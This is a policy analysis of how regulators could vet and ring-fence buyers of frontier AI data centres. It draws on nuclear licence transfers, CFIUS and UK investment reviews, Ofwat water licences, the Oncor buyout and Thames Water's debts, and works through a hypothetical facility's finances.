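Until recently, a foreign-controlled company could not hold a reactor licence. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the ban ended plans for new reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland after the American partner pulled out, leaving only the French company EDF. Congress relaxed the ban in 2024, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) updated its rules to match on 7 July 2026. The NRC's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control or Domination* (2026) allows owners from India and, except for Turkey, from members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.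 The NRC must still find that each licence would not harm national security or public health and safety.

The law firm Pillsbury notes that the new rule leaves open how the NRC will treat a buyer with some investors from other countries. The consortium that bought Aligned Data Centers would raise this question, because its member MGX is based in Abu Dhabi, which is outside the OECD.

### Entergy's Enexus plan

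In November 2007 the American power company Entergy announced that it would move six nuclear reactors into a new company, Enexus, and distribute the shares in Enexus to its own shareholders. The reactors could produce about 5,000 megawatts, and Entergy sold their power on the open market. Enexus would borrow billions of dollars, largely to pay Entergy, and the two companies would each own half of the business that operated the plants. The arrangement would have been much like that of a fund-owned data centre, with a heavily indebted owner and a separate operator.

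The NRC approved the transfer in July 2008, a year after Entergy applied. Its *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* describes how staff checked whether each plant's income would cover its operating costs, then repeated the check with electricity prices 10% lower and again with output 10% lower. Vermont Yankee would have failed on its own income, but it passed because Enexus promised the companies that owned the reactors access to up to $700 million. This promise replaced ten guarantees from Entergy's subsidiaries, totalling $315 million.

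The NRC's staff also considered who would be in charge if the operator's two owners disagreed. Entergy assured them that the operator's chief nuclear officer could always act, and spend money, to protect the public and obey the NRC's orders. A licence for a frontier compute facility could copy this arrangement almost directly by requiring that one named executive have the authority to cut off a customer, and to pay for doing so, without the owners' approval.

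The NRC turned the $700 million promise into a condition of its approval. Its *Order Approving Indirect Transfer of Facility Operating License* (2008), for a reactor at Indian Point in New York, barred the licence holder from doing anything to cancel or weaken the promise without the NRC's consent. The licence holder also had to tell the NRC whenever it drew on the money. The approval would lapse after a year if the deal had not closed, unless the NRC extended it. A time limit is useful because a buyer's finances can change greatly before a sale closes.

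In this case they did, because the financial crisis struck within weeks. Entergy still needed approval from utility regulators in Vermont and in New York, where three of the reactors stood. World Nuclear News' *New York commission rejects Entergy spin-off plan* reported that the New York regulator's staff thought Enexus would have too much debt for such a risky business. The Hartford Business Journal's *N.Y. to again look at Entergy reactor spinoff* reported that they wanted it to keep a credit rating of at least BB+, the highest grade below investment grade, and to limit dividends and share buybacks. In March 2010 Entergy offered to cut the debt by another $500 million and to restrict payments to shareholders until Enexus met certain conditions. The New York commission still voted 5-0 to reject the deal, according to Entergy's quarterly report. Entergy's chairman said there were "serious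 questions" about the basis for the decision, Power Magazine reported, but the company withdrew its petition that July.

Vermont also refused, in June 2010. The Vermont Public Service Board's *Petition of Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC, and Entergy Nuclear Operations, Inc* (2010) put Enexus's debt at 87.5% of its capital, or seven dollars of debt for every dollar of shareholders' money. Entergy's figure was about 57%. Enexus would have paid roughly $400 million a year in interest, and all its income would have come from six reactors aged 34 to 39.

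The regulators reached different decisions partly because they had to apply different tests. The NRC had to decide whether the companies holding the licences would still be qualified to hold them. Vermont's board could approve a change of control only if the change would "promote the public good", so Entergy had to show that Enexus would support the plant at least as well as Entergy did, not just that Enexus was less risky than people feared.

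The $700 million promise illustrates the difference. It would have required Vermont Yankee to draw on the money to meet the NRC's requirements, but not to pay for other work that kept the plant reliable. Entergy had also offered a $100 million loan facility for that work, but the board gave it little weight. Only Vermont Yankee's owner could have enforced the loan, and Enexus would have controlled that company completely. For this reason, the board called some of the most important protections "largely illusory". If a fund promised its own data centre operator a budget for customer verification, the regulator would likewise need a right to enforce that promise directly.

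The NRC approved a plan with $1 billion more in long-term bonds than the one the states refused. Vermont's board thought that plan would probably have left Enexus owing more than its assets were worth. The NRC's price test also looks mild in hindsight, because cheap shale gas pushed power prices down, and Entergy closed Vermont Yankee in 2014 partly for that reason. Enexus might have survived, but a review that tests only whether a company can pay its bills in slightly worse conditions can miss the risk created by its debt.

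The reviews were slow and expensive. Vermont took 29 months to decide. In early 2010 Entergy wrote off $69 million of software and financing costs, and it expected to spend about $50 million more on dismantling the plan. Still, the reactors kept running under their existing owner throughout. Most AI data centres could do the same during a review, so delay would mainly threaten the financing, because lenders' offers expire. Delay would be more harmful if the seller was running out of money and could no longer pay for safety work.

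### Tests for buyers of banks and telecoms companies

British banking law has a faster procedure. Anyone who plans to acquire 10% or more of a bank must first notify the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, and completing the purchase without its approval is a crime. In what is often called a "fit and proper" test, the authority assesses the buyer's reputation and finances, the experience of the people who would run the bank, and whether the bank could still comply with its rules. The authority has 60 working days to decide, excluding any pause while it waits for more information. If it doesn't decide in time, the law treats the purchase as approved.

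A similar test for frontier compute facilities could cover the buyer's record on export controls and security, and who would answer an emergency shutdown order at night. If the buyer is a fund, the regulator would need to examine both the manager, who makes the decisions, and the investors, who supply the money. Approval by default would be riskier here than in banking, at least at first, because a new regulator would have few staff who understood AI data centres.

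A test at the time of purchase also doesn't cover what the owner does after the sale. A fund could pass with modest debt and borrow much more two years later. Vermont's law dealt with this by requiring utilities to get the board's consent before they issued debt or pledged their property. Texas's utility regulator used its power over sales of the grid company Oncor to demand lasting protections for the company against its owner's debts.

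The rule for American radio licences closely resembles the nuclear one. Under the Communications Act, nobody may transfer control of a licence, directly or indirectly, unless the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) finds that the transfer serves the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". The FCC aims to decide within 180 days but is not required to. When a buyer has substantial foreign ownership, the FCC usually asks for advice from Team Telecom, a group of security agencies. Team Telecom has 120 days for its first review and 90 more for harder cases, and can ask for binding security promises.

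"Public interest" is a very broad test, and a regulator can use it to obtain concessions that have little to do with the licence. In May 2025 the FCC approved Verizon's purchase of the broadband company Frontier after Verizon promised to end its diversity programmes, which have no obvious connection to running a network. A consent law for AI data centres could reduce this risk by limiting the review to whether the buyer can and will perform the three duties.

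The FCC's authority would hardly affect the hypothetical facility, because renting out computing power does not require a telecoms licence. The operator might hold a radio licence for its guards' handsets, and a buyer would need the FCC's consent to take it over, but the FCC would have no reason to examine the chips.

### Foreign buyers in the United States

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies, led by the Treasury, that reviews foreign purchases for risks to national security. It can demand a mitigation agreement, a set of binding security promises, as a condition of approval. If that is not enough, the president can block the deal or order the buyer to sell.

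CFIUS can review deals that could give a foreign buyer control of a US business, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. It can also review some smaller stakes in businesses with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It has no power over a sale from one American fund to another, however much debt the buyer takes on. A foreign company that builds a data centre from scratch is also mostly outside its reach, though Dechert notes that the administration is considering wider powers over such projects.

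Within these limits, the power reaches very small deals and asset sales. ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns* reports that in January 2026 President Trump prohibited HieFo's $2.9 million purchase of a chip business from Emcore, which made components for data centre networks. That was an asset purchase, and it had closed in 2024. According to Dechert, a presidential order also forced the sale of a cryptocurrency mine within a mile of a strategic military base. A cryptocurrency mine is physically quite similar to an AI data centre, since both are buildings full of specialised chips, but the government's concern there was the location. A lawyer who advises clients on CFIUS told MLex (2026) in June that AI agents and the data centres behind them were now among the committee's top concerns.

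Refusals alone are a poor measure of the government's leverage, because CFIUS rarely stops a deal outright and companies often change or drop one before it is refused. CFIUS imposed conditions in 12% of full filings in 2025, the same share as the year before, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026). Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* counts 25 such filings and reports that companies abandoned seven deals because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or the companies would not accept the ones it proposed.

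The quality of the conditions is a greater worry. Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports that overstretched staff are producing less developed proposals, with less oversight from senior officials. A promise to "cooperate with shutdown orders" would be worth little unless it stated who must act, how quickly and with which controls.

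The legal timetable allows at most 120 days. A first review takes up to 45 days, and an investigation can take another 45, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The president then has 15 days to decide. However, CFIUS told Congress that lapses in government funding paused the deadlines for more than 120 days in total in 2025. Companies also sometimes withdraw a filing and submit it again to give the negotiations more time.

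Most CFIUS filings are voluntary, which weakens the government's position. CFIUS can investigate an unreported deal, even years later, but by then the buyer has the company. The Chinese firm Suirui bought Jupiter Systems, which supplied video equipment to the US government, in 2020 without telling CFIUS. In 2025 President Trump ordered Suirui to sell the company, and the dispute has since gone to court, according to the National Law Review. During those five years, the government had no mitigation agreement to enforce. Officials can enforce an agreement reached before closing. T-Mobile, for example, paid a $60 million penalty for breaking promises it had made to win approval of its merger with Sprint.

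### Britain's review of domestic buyers

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers British buyers as well as foreign ones. Buyers must notify the government before they take more than 25% of a company in any of 17 sensitive areas, including data infrastructure, and again before they cross 50% or 75%. A purchase that requires notification is void if completed without approval. This puts the regulator in a much stronger position than if it had to force a sale later, because the buyer's title to the shares depends on its consent.

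The government can also "call in" deals that need no notification, up to five years after they close. This power covers purchases of assets such as land and machines, and smaller stakes that give the buyer "material influence" over a company. It could apply to domestic deals such as GLIL's purchase of the Slough campus. If a fund buys a data centre and plans to resell it within five years, the government could call in the purchase at any time while the fund owns the site.

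As first written, the data infrastructure category mainly covers companies that store or process data for listed public bodies, so it would leave out an operator whose only tenant is an AI developer. In July 2025 the government proposed widening the category to cover more commercial data centres. Until such a change takes effect, the call-in power would matter more than compulsory notification for the hypothetical facility.

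Investors could try to stay below the thresholds, for example by having five funds buy 20% each. The British government can add together the stakes of investors who act together, and it can call in any single stake that gives an investor material influence. The NRC faced a smaller version of this problem with Enexus, and Entergy agreed to report anyone expected to acquire more than 5% of the shares during the review. A regulator could monitor small stakes without approving each one if the threshold for reporting were low and the threshold for consent were higher.

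The British government received more than 1,100 notifications in the year to March 2025 and imposed conditions or a prohibition in fewer than 20 cases. It cleared most of the rest within 30 working days. The act allows these measures only where there is a risk to national security, so a buyer's heavy debt or lack of trained staff would count only if it created such a risk. Officials could argue that it did for a facility training the most capable models, but probably not for an ordinary data centre.

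### Which sales need consent

Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) points out that the United States has no single set of rules for data centres. Whether a sale there needs federal review depends largely on the buyer's nationality. The table applies the existing reviews to the hypothetical facility and compares them with a licence modelled on the nuclear rules. Reactor owners and operators both hold NRC licences, so the last column assumes that the building's owner, the chip company and the data centre operator would each need a licence.

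| Sale | CFIUS, if the facility is in the US | UK act, if it is in Britain | Nuclear-style licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's shares, to another domestic fund | No review | Government can call it in | Needs consent |
| The operator's shares, to a foreign fund | Can review; filing usually voluntary | Government can call it in | Needs consent, perhaps with a nationality test |
| A passive 10% stake, to a foreign investor | Usually outside | Usually outside, unless it brings material influence | Usually outside |
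| The building, leased back to the seller | Outside for a domestic buyer; for a foreign one, depends on location and control | Government can call it in | Needs consent |
| The chips alone, moved to another site | Doubtful, because chips without staff or customers may not be a "US business" | Government can call it in | Needs consent |

The sale most likely to escape review in America is also the most ordinary kind, in which one American fund sells the operator to another that has more debt and less experience. New York and Vermont could stop Enexus only because state law gave them power over domestic changes of control. State utility regulators generally have no such power over data centres, because data centres buy electricity rather than supply it to the public.

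No government appears to have published conditions on customer verification, incident reporting or shutdown for any of the large data centre sales of 2025 and 2026. In Britain that probably means none exist, because the government normally publishes a summary when it imposes conditions. In 2024, for example, it disclosed that Vodafone and Three could merge their British networks only if they set up a committee to oversee sensitive work. In the United States the lack of published conditions is only weak evidence that none exist, because the law requires CFIUS to keep its cases confidential. A data centre could be under a mitigation agreement without local authorities or customers knowing. If its foreign owner later sold it to an American fund, CFIUS would have no power to review that sale, and outsiders could not check whether the agreement bound the new owner.

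## Ring-fencing an operator from its owner's debts

A regulator's consent to a sale does not limit the debt that the new owner takes on afterwards. A ring-fence is meant to protect the regulated company from that debt. Its rules keep the company's money, assets and decisions separate from its owners', so that the company can keep operating if the owners run out of money. The owners may still borrow as much as lenders will give them, but they cannot make the company responsible for the debt.

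Ofwat puts a ring-fence into the licence of every large water company in England and Wales. The wording is a useful model because it is public and nearly the same in every licence. The most severe test of a ring-fence came in Texas, where the state's largest grid company avoided bankruptcy when its owner went bankrupt in 2014.

### What the water licences require

The ring-fence is Condition P of each licence. Ofwat's *Instrument of Appointment by the Secretary of State for the Environment* (2024), the licence of Severn Trent Water, first requires the company to run its water business as if that were practically its only business, and as if the water business were a public limited company separate from any other business it carries on. Its board must take full responsibility for the water business and have enough independent members. The company must also have adequate money, managers and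 control systems, and it cannot meet this requirement by relying on another firm's promise to provide services.

Other clauses stop the group from using the company's money or credit. Without Ofwat's approval, the company may not lend to another group company, guarantee its debts, or sign a cross-default clause, which would make the company's own debts grow or fall due early because somebody else had defaulted. It must deal with affiliates at arm's length, on terms that unrelated parties would accept, so that an owner can't take money out through an inflated management fee. The company's own board sets the dividend policy, and dividends must not weaken the company's ability to finance its work. Since May 2023, dividend decisions must also take account of how well the company has served customers and the environment.

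Once a year the directors certify that the company will have enough money and management to do its job for at least the next twelve months. Either every director signs the certificate or the board approves it at a formal meeting. The auditors report any inconsistency they know of, and if the directors later change their minds, they must tell Ofwat. The yearly certificate makes it hard for a director to claim later that nobody asked about the company's finances.

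The licence binds only the water company, so Ofwat constrains the owners indirectly. The company must obtain a written undertaking from its ultimate controller (whoever can control or materially influence it) and from its top British holding company, if that is a different firm. They promise to give the company any information it needs to comply with its duties, and to do nothing that may cause it to break them. They must also make their other subsidiaries do the same. If an undertaking is missing, or an owner has broken one and not remedied the breach, the company needs Ofwat's approval for any new contract with that owner's group.

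The British undertakings have the same weakness as Entergy's promises about Enexus, because the owners make them to a company they control. But Ofwat can order the company to enforce the undertakings, a power Vermont's board would not have had over Entergy's loan. Few managers will want to sue their company's owners, so it would be simpler to give the regulator a direct right of enforcement, either in the undertaking itself or through a golden share.

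Condition P also requires the company to keep available, as far as is reasonably practicable, whatever a special administrator would need to run it if it failed, apart from money. If another group company supplies any of those things, they must remain available after the failure. This clause would be valuable for a data centre, where an affiliate may employ the engineers or own the software that isolates a customer.

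### When dividends stop

A cash lock-up stops payments to owners once a company's finances weaken past a set point, which Ofwat defines using credit ratings. Each water company must normally hold ratings from two agencies and keep both at investment grade, the range lenders regard as fairly safe. The lowest investment grade is BBB− (Baa3 at Moody's), and BBB is one step above it.

Since 1 April 2025, the lock-up has applied as soon as any of a company's ratings falls to BBB− or lower. It also applies when a rating has been at BBB for three months with a negative outlook or a warning of a possible downgrade, unless Ofwat decides otherwise. The company then needs Ofwat's approval to pay a dividend or to transfer almost anything of value to its group. It can still pay for services under existing arm's-length contracts. It can also keep paying interest on older loans from its owners, as long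 as it does not pay early. Infrastructure funds often invest partly through loans, so this exception can let them keep receiving interest when dividends stop.

The old trigger was one step lower, at BBB− with a negative outlook. Ofwat's *Decision under sections 13 and 12A of the Water Industry Act 1991* (2023) explains that this let a company's finances decline too far. Southern Water had made payments to its owners while one step above the trigger, and investors strengthened the company only after years of discussion. Default rates also roughly double between BBB and BBB−. Many companies and their investors objected to the change. Some argued that rating agencies work for lenders, look only three to five years ahead and are sometimes wrong. Ofwat kept the higher trigger but added the three-month period in which a company can argue that its rating is misleading.

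Wessex Water survived the 2001 collapse of its owner, the American energy company Enron, and Welsh Water survived the failure of its owner, Hyder. Ofwat credits the ring-fence with protecting both companies, but points out that the trouble in each case began elsewhere in the group. A ring-fence gives much less protection when the dangerous debt is inside it, as most of it was at Thames Water.

### The buyout of TXU

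TXU was a Texas power company whose main businesses were power stations, an electricity retailer and a grid company called Oncor. In 2007 a group led by the investment firms KKR and TPG, with Goldman Sachs, bought TXU for $69.25 a share. Including debt, the deal was worth about $45 billion, making it one of the largest leveraged buyouts ever. The buyers renamed the parent company Energy Future Holdings. They were betting that natural gas would stay expensive. Gas plants usually set the price of electricity in Texas, so TXU's coal and nuclear stations earned more when gas prices were high.

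The Public Utility Commission of Texas could not forbid the buyout outright under the applicable law, but it could keep the costs out of customers' bills. The deal closed on 10 October 2007, two weeks before the buyers, Oncor, the commission's staff and several customer groups signed a settlement in *Docket No. 34077* (2007). The commission's *Order on Rehearing* adopted the settlement's commitments in April 2008.

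The settlement put a new holding company between Oncor and its parent. Oncor got its own name and a head office in a separate building. Most of its directors had to be independent of the new owners and, until five banks that had financed the buyout sold the debt, of those banks too. The parent's board could not overrule Oncor's on dividends, borrowing or capital spending.

Oncor could not borrow, give guarantees or pledge assets to finance the buyout, or lend to or borrow from its parent's group. Its debt could not exceed the share of capital that the commission assumed when setting electricity prices, which was then 60%. Until the end of 2012, its dividends could not exceed its earnings. It also had to invest at least $3.6 billion in the grid over five years, with allowances for events outside its control. The group promised to warn new lenders that Oncor was a separate company, and to ask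 them to agree not to push it into bankruptcy.

In 2008 outside investors bought 19.75% of Oncor, which gave them a veto over dividends and, in some circumstances, budgets. A second party with its own money at stake could then help protect the ring-fence. Infrastructure funds often sell minority stakes in data centres too, and a regulator could ask for the buyers to get similar vetoes.

### The bankruptcy and the bids for Oncor

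Shale drilling made gas cheap, and the buyers lost their bet. Energy Future Holdings filed for bankruptcy on 29 April 2014 with more than $40 billion of debt. The Associated Press' *Texas Electric Regulators Nix Proposed $18B Sale Of Oncor* (2017) notes that Oncor, which served about ten million Texans, was not part of the case. Oncor kept investing in the grid, spending $6 billion to $7 billion over about five years, and funded the shareholders' part from profits it had kept.

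The ring-fence did much to keep the parent's creditors away from Oncor, but Oncor was profitable because it had a local monopoly and charged prices that the regulator set to cover its costs, while the power stations sold into a market where prices had collapsed. If Oncor's income had fallen as sharply as theirs, independent directors could not have replaced the lost income.

The parent's most valuable asset was its 80% stake in Oncor, which its creditors wanted to sell. The first serious bid came from a group backed by Dallas-based Hunt Consolidated. The group planned to split Oncor into one company that would own the power lines and another that would lease them and employ the staff. Some data centre deals separate the building from the operator in a similar way.

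The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved the split with many conditions. The company that owned the lines would have to keep funding capital projects even if the operator could not pay its rent. The line owner could not pay its own owners without the commission's consent unless at least two agencies rated it investment grade. Lenders further up the chain had to accept that they could not seize the shares above the grid company, or otherwise try to control it, without the commission's approval. Hunt rejected the conditions and the bid failed in 2016 (Wagman, 2017, *Texas Regulators Reject NextEra Bid for Oncor Unit*).

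NextEra Energy, a large and successful power company from Florida, bid next. It offered $9.8 billion for the 80% stake, about $7.5 billion of it borrowed. NextEra wanted rating agencies to treat Oncor and itself as a single credit, which required control of Oncor's money. So it asked the commission to let it appoint and remove most of Oncor's directors, and to end the minority investors' veto over dividends and budgets.

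The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order* (2017) rejected NextEra's purchase of Oncor. NextEra's group would have owed about $45 billion after the deal, and Oncor's customers would have been exposed to its riskier businesses. The only quantified benefit was a share of interest savings worth at most about $3.2 million a year. NextEra also wanted to remove two protections, concerning directors and dividends, that the commission described as among the most important in the ring-fence. NextEra asked the commission to reconsider but would not accept either protection, and the commission refused again in June, as Utility Dive reported.

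Berkshire Hathaway then agreed to pay $9 billion, but a large creditor opposed that price, and Sempra Energy of California won with $9.45 billion. Sempra accepted the ring-fence and promised to eliminate all the debt at the two bankrupt holding companies above Oncor and keep it at zero.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order* (2018) approved the sale in March with a stricter version of the 2007 terms. Seven of Oncor's thirteen directors must have had no material relationship with Sempra or any other owner for ten years. A majority of those seven can stop a dividend and must approve any budget that changes capital or operating spending by more than 10%. Dividends also stop if any of the three main credit rating agencies rates Oncor's secured debt below BBB. Sempra had to keep at least 51% of Oncor for five years, unless the commission agreed otherwise.

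Sempra kept some power over Oncor, whose chief executive cannot be appointed or removed without the votes of Sempra's two directors and which cannot file for bankruptcy without Sempra's consent. But the order binds both companies, and the commission can go to court or impose penalties if either breaks it. This is more direct than Ofwat's method of ordering a water company to enforce its own parent's promise.

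### A bad year at the hypothetical facility

To illustrate the effect of a ring-fence, suppose the fund has put the hypothetical facility's building and operating business into one company, the operator. The operator brings in $150 million a year before interest and spends $3 million of that on customer verification, incident reporting and shutdown cooperation. The fund's purchase left $1.5 billion of debt at 8%, which costs $120 million a year in interest. Before tax and repayment of principal, $27 million is left for the owners in a normal year.

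Then the tenant negotiates a lower rent, and cash flow falls by 30% to $105 million. The table compares an operator that owes all the debt with one that owes half of it, while a parent company outside the ring-fence owes the rest.

| In the bad year ($ million) | Operator owes all the debt | Operator and parent owe half each |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's cash flow | 105 | 105 |
| Compliance costs | −3 | −3 |
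| Operator's interest | −120 | −60 |
| **Left in the operator** | **−18** | **42** |
| Parent's interest | none | −60 |
| **Parent's position if it receives all the operator has left** | **no debt to pay** | **−18** |

The business as a whole is $18 million short with or without the ring-fence, but with it, the parent defaults while the operator can still pay its staff and its own lenders. If a cash lock-up stops the $42 million dividend, the operator keeps that money and the parent is short by its full $60 million. The parent's lenders may then take over its shares in the operator, subject to bankruptcy rules and any consent requirements, but the site can keep running in the meantime.

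An operator that owes all the debt cannot cover its interest and compliance costs if its cash flow falls by more than 18%, to below $123 million. With half the debt, it can withstand a fall of 58%. The temptation to neglect safety is greatest when cash flow is just below $123 million. At $121 million, an operator with all the debt could still pay its lenders on time by cutting its compliance budget from $3 million to $1 million. Lenders would notice a missed payment at once, but customers and regulators might not notice the compliance cut for months.

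The protection in this example would disappear if the fund could later move the parent's $750 million of debt into the operator, so the rules must limit the operator's own borrowing, as the Texas settlement did. The AI developer is also the facility's only tenant. If it left, cash flow could fall to almost nothing, and the ring-fenced operator would default too. Data centres therefore need a larger margin than water utilities, because most water customers cannot leave.

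### Money and conduct

A ring-fence protects a company's money and survival but does not make it behave well. An operator with $42 million in the bank can still accept a customer it should have refused or leave an incident unreported.

The Texas settlement covered Oncor's conduct in terms separate from the ring-fence. Oncor had to meet standards for the number and length of power cuts, repair street lights on time and answer customers' calls within an average of 60 seconds. If it missed the standards, it had to pay customers, but only up to $2 million a year for power cuts and another $2 million a year for slow calls. These caps were small for a company that had promised to invest $3.6 billion. In England, Southern Water had a ring-fence in its licence but still broke environmental law, and a court fined it a record £90 million in 2021.

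Ofwat found that weak finances make bad service harder to put right, though it does not argue that they automatically cause it. One water company, under pressure from its financing costs, tried to postpone important spending that its customers had already paid for. A ring-fence can therefore remove lack of money as a reason for neglecting a duty, but it does little about an owner or manager who would rather not perform it.

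Independent directors only partly protect the safety duties, because their job is to look after the company, and refusing a suspicious customer loses the company money. The conditions for the Hunt bid required the independent directors of the company owning the lines to take account of its regulatory obligations when they voted on major decisions. Directors of a data centre operator would need a similar requirement that named the three duties.

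### A version for AI data centres

The water undertaking is the easiest part to adapt, because it already covers every legal duty the company has. If a licence for frontier compute facilities contained the three duties, an owner who gave the same undertaking would promise not to do anything that might cause the operator to break them. No such licence exists, so for now the terms would have to go into a mitigation agreement or a contract.

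The compliance budget needs its own protection. The Sempra order requires Oncor to spend at least $35 million on cybersecurity over five years. An equivalent minimum for the hypothetical facility would be $15 million over five years, and the independent directors would have to approve any cut of more than 10% ($300,000 a year). The minimum should rise if the operator adds chips or customers. Meeting it would show only that the operator had spent the money, so a regulator would also need to test the quality of the work.

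The operator should directly employ the people who check customers and carry out shutdown orders, because if they work for the fund's management company, they may leave when the fund sells. Sempra also accepted that Oncor's staff would earn nothing extra for improving Sempra's results, and that Oncor would make no large compulsory job cuts for two years. A data centre's ring-fence could apply both rules to the compliance team, whose members might otherwise earn a bonus for approving a doubtful customer.

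Condition P requires a water company to get consent before transferring to an affiliate anything that a special administrator would need. For a data centre, this would include customer files, access logs, the power controls, and the passwords and keys that isolate one customer's machines. The operator should not be able to pledge any of these to lenders. If an affiliate or a cloud provider owns them, the operator needs a right to use them that continues even if that company fails or changes owner.

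The rules would also have to cover more than the operator, because in the hypothetical facility a separate company owns the chips and has pledged them to its lenders. A ring-fence around the operator alone would keep the staff and the switches in place but would not stop someone else from removing the chips. In the Hunt bid, the Texas commission faced a similar split between asset owner and operator, and it imposed conditions on both. The chip company could at least promise to give notice before moving chips and not to obstruct a shutdown.

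Many data centre operators have no credit rating, so the lock-up would need another trigger. One option is interest cover, which is the cash left after compliance costs divided by the interest due. The ring-fenced operator has cover of 2.45 in a normal year (147 ÷ 60) and 1.7 in the bad year (102 ÷ 60). A lock-up triggered when cover fell below 2 would have kept the $42 million in the company. A regulator could also add a trigger based on conduct, barring an operator that failed a shutdown test from paying dividends until it passed. Ofwat's dividend rule already links payments to performance.

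The annual certificate could include a statement, signed by each director, that the operator has the staff, records and equipment to carry out a shutdown order at any time in the coming year. An independent engineer would act as auditor and report anything inconsistent with the statement.

### The cost of capital

Owners object that a ring-fence makes investment more expensive. Seven water companies hired the accounting firm KPMG to make this case against Ofwat's higher lock-up trigger. KPMG argued that many investors buy utilities for their steady dividends and would want a higher return if a regulator could stop those dividends. It also argued that companies would be unable to choose the cheapest mix of debt and shareholders' money. Finally, it argued that managers may waste cash they do not have to pay out, so debt makes them more disciplined.

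The objection is partly right. In the hypothetical facility, the parent's lenders depend on dividends that the operator's board or a lock-up can stop. If they asked for 10% interest instead of 8%, the parent would pay an extra $15 million a year on its $750 million. The operator's own lenders would be safer and might accept 7%, which would save $7.5 million. The net cost would then be $7.5 million a year, more than a quarter of the owners' normal surplus. These rates are invented, but Moody's expected Ofwat's changes to have effects in the same directions, and called the changes positive for the operating companies and negative for the holding companies.

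Ofwat replied that the lock-up has no material effect on a company with sound finances. Only companies whose debts had put their customers at risk would pay more, and Ofwat thought their investors should bear that cost. A heavily indebted company cannot promise steady dividends even without the lock-up. Ofwat also expected cheaper debt to offset at least part of any rise in the return that shareholders demanded. It added that shares in the listed water companies had kept their usual premium over the value of their regulated assets since it first raised the idea in December 2021. That evidence is fairly weak, because the listed companies were generally less indebted than those owned by funds.

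The sale of Oncor gives another rough measure of how a ring-fence affects price. NextEra would have paid $9.8 billion for the 80% stake with the ring-fence weakened, and Sempra paid $9.45 billion, 3.6% less, with it intact. The two buyers differed in other ways, so the ring-fence may not explain the gap, but it did not deter every buyer.

The objection is stronger for data centres than for utilities. A water company cannot move to another country, and Ofwat sets its prices so that an efficient company can earn a reasonable return. A data centre operator must compete with rivals that may not face such rules, and a fund can build its next site elsewhere. But most of the extra cost comes from the parent's borrowing, so an owner can reduce it by borrowing less. If the parent in the example owed $250 million instead of $750 million, the extra two percentage points would cost it $5 million a year,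 less than the operator would save through its cheaper debt.

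## Thames Water under fund owners and creditors

Most of Thames Water's dangerous debt was inside its ring-fence. The company serves about 16 million people in and around London. It owed about £3.4 billion in 2006, when investors led by the Australian firm Macquarie bought it. By September 2026 it owed £19.81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Thames Water Debt Reaches £19.81 Billion as Ofwat Reviews Rescue Plan* (2026), and its lenders were negotiating to become its owners.

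### Macquarie's ownership and the 2018 licence

The Macquarie group paid the German utility RWE about £8 billion for Thames, including debt. Over the next ten years Thames paid out about £2.7 billion in dividends, and its debt tripled to £10.8 billion. Some of the borrowing paid for pipes and treatment works. But the BBC reported in 2017 that Thames had also used new loans to repay about £2 billion that the buyers had borrowed to purchase the company. In effect, the buyers had moved much of their purchase debt inside the ring-fence, where customers would pay the interest through their bills.

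Macquarie sold its last stake in March 2017. In the same month a court fined Thames £20.3 million, then a record for a water company, for sewage spills between 2012 and 2014. The following year, when Macquarie no longer had any money in the company, Thames agreed to return £65 million to customers because it had missed its leakage targets, on top of £55 million in automatic penalties.

The new owners included British and Canadian pension funds and state investors from China and the Gulf. Ofwat did not vet them before they bought their stakes, because it does not approve investors in water companies. It asked for public comments on them in May 2018, fourteen months after Macquarie left. Of the 16 organisations and people who replied, 11 were water companies, and nobody commented on whether the new investors could run a water utility. Ofwat's *Thames Water* (2018) concluded that the investors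 gave no cause for concern.

New licence terms that took effect that November brought the ring-fence up to the best standard in the industry and required Thames to warn Ofwat of any likely change in its ultimate controllers. They also let Ofwat order Thames to enforce the undertakings those controllers had given. Thames already had some protection, because Macquarie and the British holding company, Kemble Water Holdings, had both given undertakings in 2007. But neither the old terms nor the new ones capped the company's borrowing, as the Texas settlement had capped Oncor's. By 2018, a cap at a safe level would have forced the new owners to put in billions of pounds.

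Ofwat also needed Thames's agreement to change the licence, so it could hardly have imposed such a cap. Parliament has since let Ofwat change licences without the company's consent, subject to appeal. In 2006, when the debt was less than a fifth of what it is now, a regulator with the power to block the purchase could have made a cap a condition of approval.

### The shareholders leave

In June 2023 Thames asked its shareholders for £1 billion. MyFinanceReporter's *Thames Water Creditors Propose Enhanced £1 Billion Rescue Package* (2025) reports that they agreed to provide £750 million, then refused to pay it in March 2024, calling the company's plan "uninvestable" because of the regulator's conditions. A few days later Kemble, which had its own debts and relied on dividends from Thames, missed an interest payment on a £400 million bond and defaulted.

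Up to this point the ring-fence had worked. Kemble's lenders had no claim on Thames, which went on supplying water and paying its own debts. But Thames owed roughly ten times as much as Kemble. That summer two rating agencies cut Thames below investment grade, which put it in breach of its licence. Ofwat placed it under closer supervision, called the turnaround oversight regime. Rather than take enforcement action, Ofwat accepted formal promises from Thames to restore the ratings.

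In a Commons debate published as Westminster Brief's *Future of Thames Water*, an MP said the largest shareholders had written their stakes down to zero and withdrawn their directors. Thames still performed poorly, causing 33 of the 75 serious pollution incidents recorded at English water companies in 2024.

In May 2025 Ofwat fined Thames £122.7 million, of which £104.5 million was for failures in its sewage operations and £18.2 million was for paying dividends that its performance did not justify. One of those dividends, £37.5 million, had gone to the holding company in October 2023. Ofwat therefore enforced its new dividend rule nineteen months after that payment, and it fined the company that had paid the dividend rather than the owners who had received it. Thames could not easily afford the fine, and Ofwat let it postpone paying most of it.

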